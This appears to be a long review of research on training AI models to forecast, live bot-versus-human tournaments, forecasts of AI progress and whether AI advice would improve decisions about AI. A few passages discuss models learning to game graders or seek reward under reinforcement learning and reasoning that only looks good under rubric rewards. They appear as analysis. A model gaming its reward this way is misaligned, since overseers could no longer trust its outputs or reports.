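In both projects, the researchers gathered the evidence and the model only had to judge it. Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic did the same on a larger scale when they fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mantic used a Brier reward and about 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions, and that the model improved notably on Metaculus's benchmark. The evidence was gathered before training, so the model had no chance to learn what to look for.

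Han and colleagues instead built a system that trains on live news. It collects an average of about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. At 8 p.m. the model searches the web and forecasts events due to resolve the next day. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet when the model makes its forecasts. The following evening the system looks up the answers, scores the stored forecasts and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

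One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a given day. Such questions provide plenty of feedback, but Wei Dai's objection is about questions that are rare and slow to resolve, and progress on the daily temperature is little evidence of progress on those.

Ye and colleagues trained an agent called AlphaBet, based on GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model with 106 billion parameters. The agent could search a dated news archive, read articles and run calculations. They trained it on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket and had it forecast most of them on several dates before the outcome, which made 3,965 forecasting tasks. They then tested it on 230 events from March to May 2026 and 343 from the FutureX benchmark. Because many questions had more than two options, they scored the forecasts with Brier's original formula, which the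 Good Judgment tournament also used and which allows scores up to 2.

After training, AlphaBet's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on the first test and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX. On the first test, the option it rated most likely was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger general model, scored 0.624 on the first test and 0.497 on FutureX at high reasoning effort.

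Training the agent to forecast each event from several dates improved its score. An agent trained on the same events from only one date each scored 0.668 on the first test, about the same as the untrained model inside Murphy's BLF scaffold (0.671). The extra dates helped most with early forecasts, improving the score by 0.072 when the outcome was more than two weeks away but by only 0.017 in the last three days. Both runs made the same number of forecasts per update, but the run with several dates had almost four times as many different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from seeing events develop or from having more tasks.

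### Rewarding good reasoning instead of good luck

Outcomes are slow to arrive and depend heavily on chance, so in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) ignored them during this kind of training. Another model, GLM-5.2, graded how well the agent searched, checked its sources, reasoned, justified its probabilities and kept its notes. Each of these five areas had three criteria, scored from 0 to 2. If the agent committed a serious fault, such as inventing facts, it lost the whole grade and received a penalty.

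The agent also worked in a new scaffold. After following one line of research, it could summarize its current probabilities, the evidence and what to look for next, then discard the raw search results. Chai and colleagues added the scaffold and the training in stages to Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Version | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
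|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| With the scaffold | – | 0.193 |
| After imitating examples of its use | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Human forecasters | – | 0.134 |

PPO is an older training algorithm that doesn't compare forecasts within a group. Trained with PPO, the small model beat every larger one in the comparison on both sets, including GPT-5.5 (0.184 and 0.205). But most of the gain on Polymarket came from the scaffold and the imitation, before the rubric training began, while nearly all of the gain on ForecastBench came afterwards. The two algorithms also gave quite different results with the same rubric. With so few questions, some of these differences are probably luck.

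Chai and colleagues justify the rubric with a study of 150 attempts at 30 live questions. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the outcome correctly about as often as those without, and they conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. This could also mean that these errors hardly matter for accuracy. Chai and colleagues also prove that a rubric can give the same average training signal as outcomes do, with less noise, but they assume that the grades accurately predict the eventual score.

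If a rubric works, it could supply feedback on questions that won't resolve for decades. But on those questions it would reward whatever the grading model considers good reasoning, and human readers in the Good Judgment tournament were poor at recognising accurate forecasts from their explanations. Using a rubric also makes it harder to argue that judgment is being trained separately from capability, because the careful searching, source checking and note-taking it rewards would help with almost any research.

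### New knowledge, better reading or better reporting

Ye and colleagues ran the best experiment on where the gains come from. They saved the articles the agent found before and after training and gave each collection to several models that couldn't search. Those models also forecast without any articles. The table shows Brier scores on the paper's scale, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
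|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

The score improves by 0.074 from the top-left entry in the two article columns to AlphaBet with its own articles. Better articles account for about 0.015 of this, and every forecaster did slightly better with them. The other four fifths came from how the model used the same articles.

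The column without articles helps divide that part further. Assigning equal probabilities to all options would score 0.771. The untrained model did worse, presumably because it made confident guesses about events it knew nothing about. AlphaBet did about as well as equal probabilities, so it seems to have learned not to make such guesses. New knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the improvement, because a model that had learned useful facts about 2026 should have clearly beaten equal probabilities.

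Better reporting of ignorance accounts for about 0.035 of AlphaBet's lead. But the lead grew to 0.060 with the earlier articles, so AlphaBet also got more out of what it read. Its top option was right more often too, which supports the same conclusion because recalibration can make a forecast less extreme but normally leaves the same option on top.

New knowledge is harder to rule out for OpenForecaster. Its training questions ran to April 2025, while Qwen3-8B often treats events from 2024 as still to come. One test question asked who would give Harvard a week to produce records on its exchange visitors. The untrained model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, with about 95% confidence, because the articles described an earlier demand by her. The trained model used the question's background, which referred to the secretary of state, and correctly answered Marco Rubio, with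 a probability of 70%. This looks like more careful reading, but Rubio had taken office in January 2025, and the model may have learned that from its training questions.

There is also evidence that a model's internal activity contains better information about its uncertainty than its stated probabilities do. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes experiments with probes, small programs trained to predict something from that activity. Probes on a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters gave much better calibrated probabilities than the model stated, and the same was true of two larger models, including GLM-4.5-Air.

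If so, training may partly teach a model to put information it already represents internally into its forecasts, which would take less data than teaching it something new. Good calibration alone can't establish this, because researchers fit the probe to past outcomes, as they do with Platt scaling, and the probe may only be correcting a consistent bias. The evidence for hidden knowledge would be stronger if the probe's forecasts had better refinement than the model's own forecasts after ordinary recalibration.

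### What happens to other abilities

These papers mostly test forecasting. Turtel and colleagues used two sets of forecasting questions, Ye and colleagues two forecasting benchmarks, and Chai and colleagues three. Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster8B on three benchmarks that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions), and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). They gave the model no retrieved articles for these tests.

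Calibration improved on all three, so what the model learned about its own reliability from training on news also applied to science and general knowledge. Chandak and colleagues suggest using this calibration to reduce false statements, for instance by replacing any answer that has a probability below 10% with "I do not know". The abstract of an earlier version, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, also reports fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA.

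Chandak and colleagues compared accuracy on general benchmarks before and after training, but they conclude only that better calibration carries over. A model can become better calibrated on a science test without answering more questions correctly. If accuracy stayed about the same on each test, the results would fit the idea that judgment can be trained separately from raw capability.

Qwen3-8B may also have become better calibrated just by learning to state lower probabilities everywhere, which would have been enough if it was overconfident on all three benchmarks. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones any better than it did before training. If it doesn't, recalibrating the original model's probabilities would have achieved the same improvement with less computation.

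Training can also damage abilities it doesn't target. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* reports that open models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems got worse at some basic skills, including perception and faithfulness to sources. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as Chandak and colleagues did. But they calculate this penalty on the current task, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep unrelated knowledge.

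Ye and colleagues found a side effect of this kind when they applied OpenForecaster's method to GLM-4.5-Air. After training on articles chosen for it, the model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4. Its Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other benchmark, though the second change is within the margin of error. The model had learned to judge the evidence it was given, but it seems to have become less likely to look for more.

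Side effects may also depend on what else the model is learning. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) offers a mathematical account of why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Mixing forecasting into a model's general training might therefore teach it to reason carefully across more tasks, or to work out what the grader rewards. OpenForecaster's written reasoning sometimes discusses which probability would maximise its Brier score. Trying to maximise a proper score like this one leads to honest forecasts, but trying to maximise a rubric score could lead to reasoning that merely looks good.

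None of these papers includes in its main results the comparison that would most directly test whether judgment can be trained separately from capability. Researchers would test a model on programming, scientific research, persuasion and hacking before and after training it to forecast. They would also train a second copy of the model on another subject, such as mathematics, using the same amount of computing. If both copies improved equally at forecasting, the benefit would have come from extra training in general. If only the first improved at forecasting, and only the second at mathematics, developers would have good reason to think they can train judgment separately.

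## Live forecasting results, including forecasts of AI progress

Live tournaments avoid the leaked answers that can spoil tests on past events, and they show how the best bots compare with the best people. But they can't separate good judgment from good research, since both bots and people look up whatever they can.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots in its tournament. It picks the professionals for their record on the site, and the bots for their scores on questions that the professionals don't answer. In spring 2026, both teams answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing what the professionals had said. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was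 the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(b / p),

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 45% and the professionals 50%, the score is −10.5. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
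|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, such as 41% instead of 50%. Metaculus found that luck could hardly explain a lead that large (p = 0.00001). By summer 2026 the difference was a quarter of one percent. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much in 93.5% of such tournaments. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the rough interval in the table, so the data would also fit a real lead of several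 points for either side.

The improvement between spring 2025 and spring 2026 is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to luck. Only the best bots improved, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

Individual professionals still have an edge over the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The gap between bots and professionals may be smaller for teams than for individuals because the professionals see each other's forecasts, so each already benefits from the group. The bots work separately and have more to gain from pooling their forecasts. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

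Metaculus found that the spring bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but better on numerical ones (+3.47). The samples are small, but the pattern would make sense if bots do best when a forecast depends mostly on collecting data.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives a similar explanation for the bots' progress. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says they are now close, although he still considers their judgment generally worse than people's. He thinks they compensate by doing in half an hour research that would take him a week. For example, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. If he is right, the bots have matched the professionals'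 accuracy despite having worse judgment. Giving the bots and the professionals the same evidence, as Liptay and colleagues did with models, would test this.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions per season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, though in July Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. The high-ranking bots are specialised systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple Metaculus bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked only 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered most of the spring questions.

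### The dispute over ForecastBench

The best-known claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41), followed by systems from xAI (0.15 and 0.16) and Google DeepMind (0.14). Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill because they more often involve one-off events.

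Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament project and sells superforecasters' services, objected within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. The institute had already warned that its statistical adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time, and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

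The Metaculus results answer much of this objection, because its professionals forecast the same questions as the bots in the same week and could discuss the questions with each other. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's statement that its professionals led every competition "by a large margin". Less than six weeks later, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results, in which that margin had almost disappeared. ForecastBench may also be unfair to AI in one respect. A commenter on *How well can large language models predict the future* noted that it compares single models with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. This matters less for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

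Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, can be settled with a sports database, unlike the new geopolitical situations its clients ask about. This objection also applies to Metaculus's tournaments, and neither set of results resolves it.

Its remaining criticism is that a model could score well by repeating what the crowd thinks. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

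Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested how much ForecastBench entrants improve on the market price. ForecastBench scores each market forecast by its squared error minus that of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market. With that many entrants, a few will beat any benchmark by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests, and none did significantly better. Cassi's system (−0.0220) and the superforecasters (−0.0173) came closest.

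Without the correction, both results would be significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus thinks these results deserve some weight because other people had singled out the two entrants before the analysis. That reasoning is fair for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had ranked first on largely the same data.

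The test was also harder than the article's summary suggests. Entrants saw a price that was ten days old when forecasts were due, but the scoring used the newer, more accurate price (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). Repeating the price they saw would have scored about 70.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, but three quarters of the entrants on the leaderboard scored 70.9 or lower. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price. Without it, they typically scored 51.5, which is little better than always answering 50%.

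The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations, so none of this refutes parity. Dominus accepts the institute's claim and adds that the institute had already disclosed how much the prices help. But the analysis changes what parity means on these questions, because the best system and the superforecasters both seem to improve slightly on a crowd's forecast, and their scores don't measure how well either would do without one.

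Other evidence on whether AI can beat markets is mixed. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but the difference in Brier score is less than 0.01, and the Fed makes only eight such decisions a year. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats a founder's account of turning $35 into $2 million in seven months with a bot on the prediction market Kalshi. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, since his bot had already taken the easy money. Founders whose bots lost money are also less likely to talk about it.

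The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline. Alexander still cited the July comparison in his 19 November review of the field. Good Judgment expects a new round to have the same flaw as the old one if the superforecasters again work alone and forecast only once.

### Conditional and causal questions

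Strategic decisions depend on conditional questions, which these tournaments rarely include. These questions ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a certain party wins the election. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional question means. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still worse at this than top superforecasters. The forecasting companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer customers conditional forecasts.

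Conditional forecasts are also slow to check, because a question can't be scored unless its condition comes true. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 340 resolved questions to tell a sound forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, researchers would have to ask about 3,400 questions to get that many resolved.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would *do*. Suppose that this year is equally likely to bring many AI incidents or few. The government will pass a safety law with a probability of 80% if there are many and 20% if there are few. Without the law, the chance of a major accident next year is 30% after many incidents and 6% after few. The law would cut both figures by a third, to 20% and 4%. The correct conditional forecasts are then

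with the law: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 4% = 16.8%

without the law: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 6% = 10.8%.

The law looks harmful because governments tend to pass it in bad years. A causal forecast compares the same mix of years with and without the law, which gives 12% with it and 18% without.

Alexander suggests that AI could approximate causal forecasts by adding the other relevant factors to the conditions. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a bot. This works only if the list includes every factor that affects both the policy and the outcome, and choosing the list takes judgment. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the approach in the strategy game FreeCiv, because researchers can replay a saved game with one change.

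### Rare and distant events

Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within a few months, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2040. Two AI systems answered a question from Astral Codex Ten about how likely the rate of colds in the US was to halve by then. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but forecasters who use similar sources and methods can make the same mistake.

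In the same article, both systems forecast the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. The article's author, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided that these systems are probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he admits that it looks bad to reject the first forecast that challenged his own views. Nobody yet has a record of accuracy on such questions that could show whether he should have accepted the forecasts.

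People with good records also disagree enormously about rare events. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views of the danger from AI. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would do little to show which group was right, because both thought that was the likely outcome.

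### The record on AI progress

AI progress is a useful test of judgment because many questions about it resolve within a few years and good forecasters have done unusually badly on them. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term dangers and nearer events. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated AI progress. According to *Expert Opinion*, superforecasters had given only a 9.3% chance to the score AI reached on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, while AI experts had given it 21.4%.

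Most later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most, but several were still far too low.

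| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

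AI solved famous open problems in mathematics much sooner than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem, for example a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance that this would happen by December 2027. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's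 community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

One group did better, though mainly on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research, but 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and they overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem.

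### Why forecasters underestimated AI

One explanation is that good forecasters rely on base rates, which work badly when change is accelerating. The standard prompt for Metaculus's simple bots includes the advice that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is usually sound, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved no. For the Millennium Problems, it leads to a low probability. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in the 26 years since the prize began, or about 4% a year, close to the 5% that forecasters gave.

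However, the record of AI progress is also a base rate, and people who used it did better. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters who underestimated scores on a cybersecurity benchmark often hadn't extended trends. Todd had looked at trends but gave too much weight to the slower trend from before 2024. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. The problem may therefore be that forecasters chose the wrong past cases to compare with.

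The misses may also be due to chance, and some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is anything to explain. A 5% event should happen one time in twenty. A long list of misses is also weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because the questions are related. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90th percentile for each of ten AI benchmarks. If the results were independent, the chance of five or more exceeding those percentiles would be about 1 in 600. If one underlying pace of progress determined all ten, it would be 1 in 10.

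This defence is strongest for forecasts made at the same time. The tournament took place in 2022, the survey of researchers in 2024, Todd's formal forecasts in 2025 and the Millennium forecast in 2026. Forecasters had time to learn from earlier misses, so each repeat of the error makes chance a less likely explanation.

Superforecasters' lack of domain knowledge would explain why AI experts beat them on MATH and in Todd's comparison. Company leaders did best, perhaps because they had seen models that the public hadn't. But the researchers whose median estimate was 2054 had all published at leading AI conferences, so expertise can't be enough. The ranking may also partly reflect the period, since a company leader who always predicts rapid progress will look wise while progress is rapid but would have come last if it had stalled.

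Most likely, forecasters without close knowledge of AI assumed by default that the world changes slowly, and this shared error affected many related questions at once. Chance probably made some of the misses larger.

### Is judgment a general skill?

The tournaments give some support to the idea of a general forecasting skill. Metaculus's questions range from elections to space, and the same professionals and bots do well across them. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters matched the experts overall, although they weren't specialists in most of the subjects.

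The record on AI suggests that part of this skill is habits that suit slow-changing subjects. Superforecasters normally forecast much better than the public, but in Todd's comparison both were among the groups that missed by the most. AI forecasters seem to have the same problem, since they shared in the 5% forecast. Lee and colleagues had also found that models expect too little growth in simulated worlds, where human reputation and politics play no part.

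Training a model on forecasting outcomes could improve its Brier score but make it worse at recognising when a trend is about to transform a field. Most of the available questions resolve within weeks, and on many of them the right answer is that little will change, so the model could learn to favour the status quo. Developers could check for this by scoring the model separately on questions about fast-changing subjects, before and after training. They could also give some copies of the model up-to-date figures on AI progress. If those copies stopped underestimating progress, the error would be mainly due to gaps in the model's knowledge. If they still underestimated it, training would have to change how the model weighs trends against the status quo.

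## Would better AI judgment improve decisions about AI?

Mistaken forecasts about AI do the most damage when governments and AI companies act on them. Some researchers therefore hope that AI with better judgment would help people manage AI itself. The argument has four premises:

- bad outcomes from AI would come largely from mistaken beliefs;
- AI could correct those beliefs;
- the people who make the decisions would listen;
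- the tools would arrive before the most important decisions.

Finnveden defends the first premise in his essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) defends the second, arguing that people are approaching advanced AI with little idea of what the key choices will be, and that AI forecasting and scenario tools could help. The proposal that Wei Dai questioned goes further and includes the hope that people could coordinate around AI advisers' warnings against an intelligence explosion.

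The premises can each be partly true, but their shortfalls multiply. Suppose mistaken beliefs cause half of the risk, AI could correct 40% of them, leaders would act on half of the corrections, and the tools arrive in time for half of the decisions. AI advice would then remove

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%

of the risk. These figures are invented, and removing 5% of a very large risk could still be worth a lot. But the sum shows that doubling how often leaders listen would help exactly as much as doubling the number of mistakes that AI can correct.

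### Mistaken beliefs and conflicting goals

Finnveden thinks that hardly any powerful people want AI to take over, but that many underestimate the risk. His probability of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if he knew that people would have well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is a personal estimate, but people clearly disagree about the facts. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together two groups whose estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe differed so widely that at least one group was badly wrong.

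Accurate beliefs may not be enough, though. Suppose two companies both believe that each company that rushes its work adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. Each also values getting ahead of its rival, or not falling behind, as much as avoiding 8 points of risk. Each company therefore gains by rushing, whatever the other does. But if both rush, neither gets ahead and the risk rises by 10 points, which both consider worse than neither rushing. A perfect forecast would only confirm what they already believe. They need an agreement that lets each check whether the other is complying, and forecasts could help with that only indirectly, for instance by estimating how likely a rival is to cheat.

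Leaders may also want different things. One government might accept a 2% risk of catastrophe for a military advantage that another considers worthless. Finnveden replies that better forecasts would help with moral disagreements too, by showing what each principle would lead to and which disputes rest on facts. That is plausible for some disputes, but leaders could still disagree after agreeing on the consequences.

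### Which mistakes could AI correct?

The best AI systems now forecast short-term events about as well as top human forecasters, but policy decisions depend on forecasting what a policy would cause. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, examined forecasts of causal effects, using 3,068 effects from 39 papers. She thinks AI could inform many decisions, because decision-makers often have no randomised trial to go by, so an AI forecast only has to beat the human guess they would otherwise use. AI policymakers usually have no trial either, but a forecast about an AI treaty also couldn't draw on trials of similar policies, as forecasts about economic programmes often can.

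Both human and AI forecasters have also predicted AI progress poorly. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the course of AI will be even harder to predict from now on, because it increasingly depends on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture. People who have forecast AI well mostly did so by extending technical trends. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical forecasts held up much better than its political ones.

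Forecasts about AI and biological weapons show that the errors don't all go in one direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters, most of whom expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

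In a later study, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices with laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The table compares the share who completed all three core tasks with the median forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected beforehand and reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

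| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

People expected AI to take longer to pass a difficult test than it did, and they overestimated how much AI would help a beginner with lab work. An adviser that raised every estimate of AI's power would have corrected the first mistake and made the second worse. Superforecasters came closest to the result, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

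### Trials of people with AI advice

Even an accurate adviser improves decisions only if people use its advice well. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a share index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the computing power of the bitcoin network. They randomly assigned each person one of three chat assistants. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time. The first had a prompt based on the habits of superforecasters, and the second was told to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The third assistant was a weaker model told not to forecast.

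The table shows people's average errors, scaled so that the questions are comparable. Lower is better.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good-forecasting prompt | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, overconfident prompt | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants clearly helped, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.391). The bitcoin question had an outsized effect on this result, perhaps because some people confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. Users of the overconfident assistant gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the correct answer. Without that question, the assistant prompted to forecast well reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a significant difference (p = 0.024). But the researchers chose to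 leave the question out after seeing the data.

Even on that more favourable analysis, people got nearly three quarters of the benefit from an assistant instructed to reason badly, so most of the gain came from something both assistants had. That may have been GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge of roughly how large these quantities usually are, in which case capability helped more than judgment. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest instead that discussing numbers with the assistant made people think harder. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction (2026)*, a survey of the field, notes that the trial doesn't isolate the mechanism. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much either assistant improved on unaided forecasting.

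People didn't simply copy the advice. When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the number of commercial flights by 46%. The other assistant's errors were 20% and 4%. Yet people with the overconfident assistant made smaller errors on the flights question than people with the more accurate one.

Bad advice may harm groups more than individuals. Independent errors tend to cancel out in a median, but people who consult the same assistant may make the same error. Excluding the bitcoin question, the median forecast of the overconfident assistant's users had an average error of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for users of the weaker model and 0.11 for users of the good-forecasting assistant. With all six questions included, however, the overconfident assistant's users had the best median, so the evidence is mixed.

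*The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* describes a new form of social influence in which many people privately consult the same authoritative AI. If a minister, a company's board and a newspaper all asked the same model about an AI risk, they might take their agreement as confirmation even though it came from a single opinion.

A newer experiment measured how far people move towards advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI (2026)* estimates the weight w in

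final forecast = (1 − w) × first forecast + w × advice.

Participants gave a weight of 0.65 to forecasts from an "enterprise" AI, the kind a company provides, and 0.55 to those from a personal AI or a human expert. Someone who first said 40 and then saw an enterprise AI's forecast of 60 would typically have moved to 53. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so people may trust all three sources about equally. Final forecasts were more accurate on average than first forecasts in every part of the experiment. But participants in such experiments have little reason to defend their first answer, unlike a leader who has already promised a product or a law.

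### Would decision-makers listen in time?

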